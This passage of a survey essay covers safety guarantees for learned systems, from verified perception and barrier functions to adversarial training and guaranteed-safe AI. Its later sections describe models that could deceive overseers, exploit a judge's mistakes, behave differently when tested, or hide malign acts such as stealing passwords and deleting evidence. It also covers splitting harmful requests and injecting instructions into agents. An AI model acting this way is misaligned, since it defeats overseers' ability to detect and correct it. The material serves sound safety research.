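Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected system is safe if the software conforms to the contract, which requires the true state to lie inside the learned set. On held-out data, it did so 91.2 percent of the time. The 12 remaining failures are consistent with the theorem, because Miao and colleagues trace all of them to moments when the state lay outside the set. They point out that any method that learns the set from data will face this problem.

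### When the surroundings change

A contract that held in one place may fail in another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) try to quantify that risk in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*.

The method divides the possible states into small tiles. In each tile, it collects many estimates from the vision software and counts how often each size of error occurs to estimate its probability. A finite sample cannot determine these probabilities exactly, so the method represents each one as an interval, such as 5 to 12 percent. A program called a model checker then finds the most harmful probabilities the intervals allow and uses them to calculate a lower limit, 1 − β, on the chance that a run is safe.

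For a new environment, the method collects fresh data and works out how plausible it is that the new error probabilities lie inside the old intervals. Call this confidence 1 − γ. The final guarantee has one probability inside another:

P[ P(a run is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ

With 1 − β = 0.69 and 1 − γ = 0.7, for example, an engineer may be 70 percent confident that at least 69 percent of runs will be safe. This is much weaker than the word "guarantee" suggests, although both uncertainties are explicit.

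In the first case study, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint without hitting either of two barriers, using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. The model checker guaranteed a success rate of at least 69 percent from the farthest starting point and at least 84 percent from one of the nearest. These guarantees were conservative, since the agent succeeded in every simulated run under unchanged conditions. They also depended heavily on tile size. In a small separate test with the same agent and sensor, halving the width of the tiles raised the guaranteed rate from 3.6 percent to 99.98 percent.

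Peper and colleagues then added a constant bias to the estimates. Across ten biased environments, the agent's success rate ranged from 2.5 to 50.5 percent, and the method's confidence that the old model still applied was 0 in every one. Without the bias, that confidence was between 65 and 78 percent. The method clearly separated biased environments from unbiased ones, but the researchers had left out milder biases because they could not tell whether those environments fell outside the model. A slow drift that produces such mild biases is probably the harder case in practice. The confidence figure is also a median over tiles, so half of the tiles may fit the new environment less well than the median, and a vehicle can crash in any of them.

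In the second case study, a network estimated the position of a small car from noisy pictures, and the car had to reach the top of a hill within 200 steps. From two starting states, the guaranteed chance of success was 99.91 percent. In both, the car was already well up the slope and moving towards the goal at or near its top speed, so they must be among the easiest starting states. The model had only two dimensions, position and speed, while a model of a car in traffic would need many more. Peper and colleagues name scale as the most obvious limitation of the approach.

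### Guarantees that assume a safe controller

Even perfect perception would leave a gap. A car travelling at 30 metres a second that can slow by 6 metres a second every second needs 75 metres to stop. If its software correctly detects a stationary lorry 60 metres ahead, the car will still hit the lorry at about 13 metres a second. For a vehicle at distance p from an obstacle, with speed v and maximum braking u, the states from which it can avoid a collision satisfy

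p ≥ v² / 2u

and this set is smaller than the set of states in which no collision has happened yet.

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that many papers on robot safety confuse the two sets. The target is a popular tool called a control barrier function, a function b(s) that is zero or more in the states where the robot should stay. Its central theorem is that the robot never leaves this set if, in every state, some control that the motors can deliver keeps

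db/dt ≥ −αb

for a chosen constant α > 0. As b approaches zero, the robot may approach the boundary only ever more slowly, so it never crosses. The theorem is correct. But someone has to prove that such a control exists everywhere in the set, given the real limits of the brakes and motors. Papers often skip this step, and their result then amounts to saying that the robot is safe if there is a controller that keeps it safe.

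Kim adds that experiments may not expose the omission, because researchers often model the robot as able to stop instantly. In a simulation with ten obstacles in a 10-by-10-metre square, such a robot never collided in 100 runs, even with a crude rule that checked only its next position. Under a similar rule, a robot with momentum collided in 87 to 93 percent of runs. A barrier function with a cautious α reduced that rate to 0, but with a less cautious α it was as high as 82 percent. Kim does not treat the zero as proof of safety, since a later run could still fail.

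The lane-keeping car above has the flaw that Kim describes. It slides sideways on command and has no sideways momentum, so its one-line proof would not apply to a real car. Miao and colleagues are more careful and compute an approximate safe set with a purpose-built tool, but their theorem also assumes a controller that is safe under perfect perception. Their evidence for that assumption is that all 54 scenarios ended well when the controller used the true state, which Kim would count only as a good test result. No amount of test driving can show that a car is safe by Kim's standard. A manufacturer who relies on test driving is making a statistical claim instead, which may be sound if it is presented as one.

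Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) suspect that many analyses take accurate sensing for granted without writing it down. For *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, they collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on machines under computer control. They explain that a guarantee that holds for a model also holds for the real machine if the assumptions linking the two are true. More than half of the labels they gave to assumptions concerned the mathematical model, and only 8.5 percent concerned sensing or perception. Assumptions about perception appeared less often behind safety guarantees than behind performance guarantees. The survey covered papers from control and verification and left out security research, so it is weak evidence of how often anyone considers an attacker.

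### CertVLA

Vision-language-action models use one network to turn camera images and an instruction, such as "put the red block in the bowl", into movements for a robot arm, so there is no separate estimate of the robot's position for a contract to bound. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, warn that one error can cascade through a long sequence of actions, and list certified robustness for whole sequences among the field's open problems.

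*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attempt to defend against an attacker who can put anything inside one region of the camera image, as long as the region fits into a square of a known size. The region may be a printed patch or a pattern on an object, and it may move between decisions. The defence uses a set of masks already used for single images, at least one of which covers the attacked region wherever it is.

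For a classifier, the defender can check whether two masked copies of an image get the same label. Robot actions are lists of continuous numbers, and hiding a corner of the table will change them slightly even when nobody is attacking. Lu and colleagues therefore need a tolerance. They record unattacked runs and measure, for each pair of masks i and j, how much the action usually changes when mask j joins mask i. Call this usual amount Qᵢⱼ. (They use the 95th percentile.) Then they divide each observed change by the usual one:

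zᵢⱼ = distance(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ) / Qᵢⱼ

Here Aᵢ is the action the model outputs with mask i, and Aᵢⱼ is the action it outputs with masks i and j together. A second set of unattacked runs determines a single threshold τ for all pairs.

When the robot needs a new action, the program works through these steps:

1. Cover the image with mask i and compute the action Aᵢ.
2. Add every mask j in turn and compute zᵢⱼ.
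3. If every zᵢⱼ is at most τ, carry out Aᵢ and mark the decision as certified.
4. If any zᵢⱼ is larger, drop mask i and try the next.
5. If no mask passes, carry out the action that came closest, and mark the decision as uncertified.

A run is certified only if every decision in it is certified. The checking can be slow. With 64 masks, one of the paper's settings, the program needs at least 65 calls to the model to accept a single action. Trying every mask could take up to 4,160 calls, although the program abandons a mask at its first failure.

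The proof follows the one for single images. Some mask j* hides the whole attacked region, so with masks i and j* applied, the model proposes the same action as it would without the attack. The program has checked that Aᵢ is close to that action. So at every decision in the run, whatever the attacker printed, the robot does something close to what the model would have proposed from a view without the patch.

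The robot may still do the wrong thing even if its actions are consistent. The two masks may hide the cup it is supposed to pick up, and the reference action may then be a bad one. Small deviations within the tolerance may also add up. Lu and colleagues therefore add a condition they call dual-mask rollout correctness, which requires every run to succeed if all its actions stay within the tolerance of some patch-free, doubly masked proposal. If this condition holds, a certified run is guaranteed to succeed.

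The argument depends mostly on that condition, which is uncomfortably close to the conclusion. Kim's complaint would apply if Lu and colleagues had left the condition unstated, but they present it as a separate premise and distinguish between the two guarantees. They support it with tests in which the models still did their tasks with parts of the image hidden.

The researchers tested four models in simulation on 40 household-style tasks. The table gives the share of attacked runs that succeeded with the defence, followed by the share that both succeeded and had a certificate for every decision.

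| Model | Patch attack, succeeded / also certified (%) | Texture attack, succeeded / also certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained on masked images | 94.0 / 82.5 | 70.3 / 56.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 / 94.0 | 78.0 / 76.8 |
| π₀ | 83.5 / 61.8 | 84.0 / 62.5 |
| π₀.₅ | 90.8 / 76.5 | 94.5 / 88.5 |

These averages hide some weak spots. On the longest tasks, the retrained OpenVLA succeeded in only 37 percent of runs under the texture attack.

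The results on a real robot were much lower. Lu and colleagues had a robot arm pick up an object and put it down elsewhere, using one camera on its wrist and another facing the scene, and repeated the task ten times. The π₀.₅ model succeeded 90 percent of the time without an attack and 40 percent with a physical patch. The defence raised success under attack to 60 percent, and in 30 percent of trials the robot succeeded with a certificate for the whole run.

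With ten trials, the improvement from 40 to 60 percent is a difference of two runs, which could easily be due to chance. Three certified successes in ten trials are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The certified rate also depends on τ, which Lu and colleagues chose so that an unattacked run passes all its checks at least half the time. A larger τ would certify more runs, but each certificate would allow the robot's actions to differ more from those it would take without the patch.

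In the three runs that make up the 30 percent, people observed the robot succeed, but the certificate covers only the consistency of its actions and does not guarantee success. A different patch could have led the robot through different positions, and the guarantee would extend to them only under the further condition. Task success is also different from safety. An arm can knock over a glass while putting the block in the bowl, or drop the block without harming anyone. To certify safety, someone would first have to define which states are unsafe, as Miao and colleagues did for the car.

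Still, CertVLA's certificate comes closer to system safety than a certificate for a single label does, because it covers a sequence of decisions, each of which changes the next image. I would not expect smaller pixel budgets or higher leaderboard scores to bring the same progress.

### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers adversarial examples by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life. Technical measures against weaknesses specific to AI must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

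This is the broad definition of an adversarial example, with no limit on how far the input may differ from an ordinary one, so a patch or a costume counts as much as a faint perturbation. Article 15 sets no norm, budget or minimum score. It requires providers to state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not its robust accuracy. It leaves the Commission to encourage suitable benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

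A separate paragraph of the article requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in themselves or their surroundings, even when there is no attacker. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. The duties apply to the whole system, so making a car or robot stop safely when its camera software fails is relevant to meeting them, and a certificate for the software alone is at most part of what is needed.

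None of these duties applies yet. The first were due on 2 August 2026, but shortly before that date an amending law postponed the high-risk rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as some systems for hiring or biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

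The amendment also moved machinery, including robots, to the part of Annex I that already contained road vehicles, where the high-risk rules do not apply directly (*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*). The technical requirements for machines will have to come through a further act under machinery law. Until then, as the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP notes, that law's general health and safety requirements still apply in full, though there are no harmonised standards for AI under it yet.

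## What it takes to guarantee a model's overall behaviour

The lane-keeping car had to always stay within 0.9 metres of the centre of its lane, a safety rule that anyone could check. Developers want similar rules for chatbots and for AI agents that run programs and send emails, such as never helping anyone build a bomb. A rule like this has to hold for every input, including those unlike anything in a test set.

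### Failures without an original input

Pixel-level robustness compares the model's answer on a changed picture with its answer on the original. If the picture shows a cat, "dog" is a mistake, but for another picture "dog" would be correct. An overall-behaviour guarantee instead names a set B of unacceptable outputs and excludes them across the whole range of use X:

for every x in X: f(x) is not in B

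The position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to explain why large language models are harder to secure than image classifiers. Swapping the cat in a picture for a dog is not an interesting attack on a classifier, so researchers allow only small changes that leave the cat in place. When the goal is to stop a language model from giving bomb instructions, there is no reason to limit how an attacker changes the prompt. The table summarises the difficulties the paper describes.

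| Question | Small changes to an image | Harmful output from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What is a failure? | A wrong label | "Harmful" has no formal definition |
| What may the attacker do? | Change each pixel value by up to ε | Send any input, and in some cases retrain the model |
| How do researchers search for failures? | They follow the gradient | Text is discrete, so gradients help less, and people still find the strongest attacks |
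| How do they count failures? | They compare labels | A person or another model judges each output |

The judges make mistakes, and many automated ones count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score and still make the same mistakes as the judge. A model can also satisfy the rule by refusing every request, just as a classifier can be perfectly stable by labelling every image "ship", so researchers have to measure usefulness as well.

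Some researchers think that the new problem is easier in one respect, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs altogether, whereas a classifier must answer "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. B, the set of unacceptable outputs, then has to include combinations of answers that are acceptable individually but not together, and these are much harder to list.

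### Legal moves that beat superhuman Go programs

A system can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes that an amateur would avoid. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They trained a second program by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters or gradients.

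The attacking program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and training it took less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. It wins mainly by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and leave the ring open to capture. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the attacker won 72 percent of games. Human experts learned the method and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

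All the moves were legal, and the attacker did not have to stay close to any original game, so there was no perturbation to limit.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added positions from the attack to the program's training games. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The third was a new Go program based on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network. The team trained new attackers against each defended program.

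| Defence | Games won by the old attack (%) | Games won by a new attack (%) | Computation for the new attack, as a share of the defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions added to training | 0 | 92 | 8 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few | 90 | 26 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5 | 78 | – |

The programs searched to different depths in these tests, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. The defences helped somewhat. Another attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the nine-round defender's computation, won 81 percent of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it examined 4,096.

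Most of the new attacks still used a ring of stones, with a slightly different shape or different stones inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against. The defended programs had learned to handle the rings they had seen without learning the general rule. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, but in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them.

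Go should favour defenders, because the rules are exact, the attacker has few options at each turn, and the programs are superhuman. These results are therefore strong evidence that more capable systems will not automatically become reliable in the worst case.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Some failures happen without an attacker. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

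In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but behaves as though it were maximising a different reward from the one used in training. In one example, developers trained an agent on game levels with a reward R, which was 1 for reaching a coin. On new levels, the agent behaved as though it were maximising R′, which was 1 for reaching the right-hand end. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so an agent that ran right would earn the same reward as one that pursued the coin.

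An average score can hide the problem. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained this way got randomly placed coins in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. Better avoidance of hazards could explain the small difference. The trained agent probably picked up most of its coins only because they lay on its route.

More varied training largely solved the problem in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2 percent of training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later collect them anywhere. But developers have to know to vary the coin's position. They would not learn this from adversarial training on pixels, because changing each pixel value by up to 8 levels cannot move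 a coin across the screen.

### Christiano's proposal for the worst case

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how developers might train models that never fail too badly, even on rare or unfamiliar inputs. He was mainly concerned with malign failures, in which a model uses its abilities to do something actively harmful, such as copying its user's passwords and deleting the evidence. An agent that books the wrong flight because it misread a date has made an ordinary mistake.

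He started with adversarial training, but without a limit on the size of the change. One model searches for any input that makes another model do something unacceptable, and developers train the second model on the cases found. In the notation used earlier, the aim is roughly to

minimise over θ: E[ task loss ] + λ · max over x in X of C(x, f(x))

C is 1 if an overseer judges the act unacceptable and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The maximum is taken over every input in the range of use, and the overseer has to judge each case. In adversarial training on images, the maximum is taken only over small changes to a known picture, and the original label shows whether the answer is wrong.

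Christiano's second method was verification, which means proving that no input leads to an unacceptable act. Large models are hard to verify, and nobody can write down exactly what "unacceptable" means. He suggested training a slow, careful model of the overseer's judgments and using it as the specification. That shifts the difficulty to the model of the overseer, but this model can be much slower because developers don't have to run it every time someone uses the system.

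Christiano also hoped that researchers could look inside a model and work out when it would misbehave. A malign failure takes skill, and training develops skill only in parts of a model that are active during training. The parts that would cause harm should therefore be doing something on the training data, where researchers can study them. He warned that this argument is subtle and easy to get wrong.

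DeepMind (2019) set out a similar programme of adversarial testing, robust training and formal verification for finding and removing errors in learned models.

### Searching over descriptions

An adversary may be unable to construct the input that triggers a failure. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number published as a factoring challenge. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but finding them is extremely hard. An adversary that has to supply a complete input will probably never trigger the failure, though the factors may appear in the model's input years later if someone publishes them.

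The adversary can still describe the input as "a text that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano suggested searching over such descriptions, and in 2019 Evan Hubinger developed the idea in more detail as relaxed adversarial training. If α is a description and x is an input from real use, the penalty is

P( x fits α ) × P( the model acts unacceptably, given that x fits α )

For example, if one input in a million fits the description and the model would misbehave on half of those, the penalty is 0.0000005. Developers would have to weight such a small penalty heavily if the act were catastrophic. Multiplying by the probability that an input fits the description also limits the penalty from unfair descriptions. "An input that would make the model want to kill everyone" describes a failure by definition, but if practically no real input fits it, the penalty is close to zero.

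Someone has to estimate both probabilities without seeing an example. For this, Hubinger proposed an amplified version of the model, a more capable overseer built from the model itself. The overseer would have to predict the model's behaviour on inputs that nobody can produce, and Hubinger concluded that this depends on progress in understanding what happens inside models.

### Recognising an unacceptable act

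Both versions work only if the overseer can recognise an unacceptable act. People can easily tell whether a character in a story gets hurt, but they are much less reliable on technical questions. Rando and colleagues note that people without expertise struggle to judge whether a chatbot's bomb instructions would work.

Developers can train another model as the overseer, but the overseer may have adversarial examples of its own. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that when an overseer provides the training signal, the training objective rewards exploiting its mistakes. The main model can raise its score by behaving better or by producing bad outputs that the overseer wrongly approves. This can happen without an outside attacker, because training already searches for high-scoring outputs.

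Penalising every bad act the overseer detects may therefore leave the ones it can't detect. Hubinger answers that the overseer only has to work until the model becomes able to deceive it, and that developers could use this time to train in some simple, easily checked property that rules out deception. This makes the overseer's task easier, but assumes that such a property exists and that developers start early enough.

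### What a failed search proves

Suppose a model behaves acceptably on n random inputs, and people then use it m times. If every possible failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, and the inputs in both periods come from the same source, the probability of at least one unacceptable act in use is

m / (m + n + 1)

If all failure rates are considered equally likely before testing, a model that passes a million tests without a failure has about a 1 percent chance of failing at least once in the next ten thousand uses, 50 percent in the next million and 99 percent in the next hundred million. A developer with good reason to expect a very low failure rate could justify lower figures. But this calculation doesn't apply if attackers choose the inputs, or if the model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves differently.

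A directed search finds failures much faster than random testing, but each new kind of failure can take much longer to find than the last. Christiano gives the example of a search that needs 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth kind of failure. In a year, it would find 24 kinds. With a thousand times as much computation, it would find only about ten more, while the world might contain hundreds. Nobody knows whether real failures follow this pattern, but the Go results are compatible with it.

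Ordinary use can also uncover failures that tests have missed, though this helps only if the first failures are not catastrophic. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that the company had given to a limited group of its staff. The staff observed new kinds of such failures, and OpenAI paused access. It built tests based on these failures, improved the model's training, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

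### A filter for injuries

Even a good search finds only some of the unacceptable cases, so training on those has to remove the ones it missed too. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test of this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. Attackers could write any text, as long as people agreed that it described an injury.

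The researchers trained the classifier on three sets of attacks. Contractors wrote the first 1,492 examples by hand. A language model then made 12,514 more by paraphrasing such examples. For the last 4,904, the contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score.

The filter rejected anything the classifier scored above about 0.2 percent, so it discarded about a quarter of harmless passages. People still judged the continuations that passed almost as good as unfiltered ones.

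| Measure | Before training on attacks | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random test set | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Attacks took about twice as long, but an attacker with half an hour would still typically succeed. The random test showed no obvious damage to ordinary performance from the training, but two misses are too few to detect a modest improvement.

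The team later said that its first public account had been too positive and that the project had fallen well short of its aim, a filter with no failures anyone could find. Using the tool, one researcher took about 40 minutes to get a violent sentence past the final filter. In the sentence, a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. Most of the contractors' examples had been borderline injuries, so the classifier had trained on few cases this blatant.

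The researchers also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks. They had used a small model and rarely updated it during the attacks. They concluded that robustness is hard to achieve, but not that it is impossible.

Later work has found much the same pattern. The Go programs were far more capable than this classifier, but they also learned to resist the attacks they had seen and then lost to slightly different ones. Rando and colleagues say that newer language models may well be harder to attack on average, but that worst-case security has barely improved. CoinRun is more hopeful, since a few varied levels taught agents to pursue the coin almost anywhere. The difference may be that "go to the coin" is a simple rule that covers every case, while no such rule exists for injuries. However, the Go programs did not learn the rule for rings of stones,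 even though it is simple too.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone will never justify high confidence in a powerful system. They want AI developers to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically what could happen after each possible action by the AI.
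- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI's actions meet the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that they don't.

The guarantee has the form

P( the outcome violates the specification, according to the world model ) ≤ p

Suppose an AI controls the heating in a chemical plant, and the specification requires a tank to stay below 50 degrees. The AI proposes a valve setting. If the world model gives a range of 40 to 48 degrees for that setting, the verifier approves it. If the range is 40 to 55, the verifier rejects it, even if the real temperature would have been 45. The AI can be any kind of model, and nobody has to understand how it works. The safety proofs for cars in the previous section have the same structure.

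### Whether the world model is good enough

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof applies to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification showed that certain bugs would not make the software fail, but it could not guarantee that the spacecraft would land safely or that a transistor would not break. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in a Mars mission.

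The problem is worse in biology. Dickson argues that to prove a new virus is harmless, someone would have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

Dalrymple and colleagues do not claim that a world model has to be exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposal, explains that the model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For the chemical plant, the model can predict a wide temperature range, but the true temperature has to lie within it. Software can also compare the predictions with measurements while the system is running, and switch to a simpler backup if they disagree.

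The proposal includes a simple calculation of what an imperfect model costs. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a model takes 1,000 steps and each step independently has a probability ε of failing, the probability that no step fails is (1 − ε)^1,000. This is 99.9 percent when ε = 0.000001 but only 37 percent when ε = 0.001. Engineers therefore have to show that ε is very small, which requires real-world evidence that may go out of date when conditions change.

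People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model should contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that a plan should pass only if it is safe under all of them. That may work for a self-driving car near a pedestrian who could step off the kerb at any moment, since the car can slow down. For an AI that advises a government, the set of possible human reactions may be so wide that no useful plan passes.

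The strongest reply to this objection is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But people might not be able to read or check the AI's own model even if it is accurate, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy and interpretability may conflict.

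### Writing down what safety means

Engineers routinely write specifications for avoiding collisions or for keeping a medical device within safe limits. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to formalise, because the same advice can help one person and hurt another. Dickson gives the example of a genuine photograph, which can mislead people out of context.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. Level 0 is no specification, level 3 is a set of handwritten rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise, and level 7 captures everything that people might want in every context. Some intermediate levels use neural networks to connect words such as "harm" to physical events. An attacker could look for adversarial examples against those networks, much as they could against the perceptual distances discussed earlier.

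In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because developers still have to convince others that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means working out what could go wrong and how.

Defenders of the approach reply that even narrow guarantees would be valuable. One commenter on Dickson's essay points out that the proposals include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain listed pathogens. Checking a DNA sequence against a list does not require simulating a human body. Such a synthesiser could still make a dangerous pathogen that isn't on the list, so the guarantee is useful but much narrower than "this machine cannot cause a pandemic".

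### What a verifier can prove

Some critics cite a theorem that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program will ever do something harmful. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risks, replies that it is still possible to prove things about a particular program. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Steve Omohundro, who helped write the 2024 proposal, argues in a comment on Dickson's essay that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified, instead of building them first and looking for a proof afterwards.

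The size of current models is a more practical obstacle. The vision transformers in the 2026 verification contest had fewer than 80,000 parameters. Guaranteed safe AI can partly avoid this difficulty by checking each plan the AI proposes rather than the network that produced it. Better automated provers would make the checking easier but would not supply a missing specification or measurements of the real world.

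The proof can also cover a short period. In the black-box simplex architecture, a capable but untrusted controller runs the system, and a simple backup controller is ready to take over. At each step, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next few moves. This suits machines that have a safe state to return to, such as a car that can stop. It is less useful for an AI agent whose actions can't be undone, such as sending a confidential email.

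In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that a system cannot be safe, trusted and generally intelligent all at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability. These definitions are very strict, and a system that never makes a false claim could still do a great deal of physical damage. The theorem therefore limits what anyone can promise about a system that is both truthful and generally intelligent, but it does not rule out proving a narrower property, such as that a tank stays below 50 degrees.

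### What carries over from pixel-level research

Researchers who study overall behaviour have borrowed some of their best methods from work on small perturbations. The Go experiments depended on adaptive evaluation, which tests a defence against new attacks designed to beat it. If Tseng and colleagues had tested the defended version of KataGo only against the old attack, it would have won every game. Ziegler and colleagues measured how long people needed to find new failures, which is more informative than measuring accuracy on a fixed set of known failures.

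The min-max form of adversarial training also applies to a model's overall behaviour, but each part becomes harder to compute. A developer who wants to rule out every unacceptable act has no perturbation budget to limit the search, often has no useful gradient to guide it, and has to obtain a judgment on each case.

Pixel-level research also shows the value of claims exact enough to refute. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to advance scientific understanding work on similarly well-defined problems about language models. They argue that if the field can't solve these, it has little hope of solving vaguer ones. Solving the well-defined problems may still not be enough, because robustness to small pixel changes has carried over poorly to other kinds of change.

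Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent reads, is one promising candidate for a guarantee. An attack's success is often easy to measure, for example by checking whether the agent sent the attacker's email. A developer could therefore make an exact claim, such as that no text in any web page can make the agent email an address its user has not approved. Ordinary software outside the model can enforce this by checking every address, so the guarantee holds for all inputs even if the model is easily fooled. The agent could still send false information to an approved address, and preventing that would again require a way to define and recognise false information.
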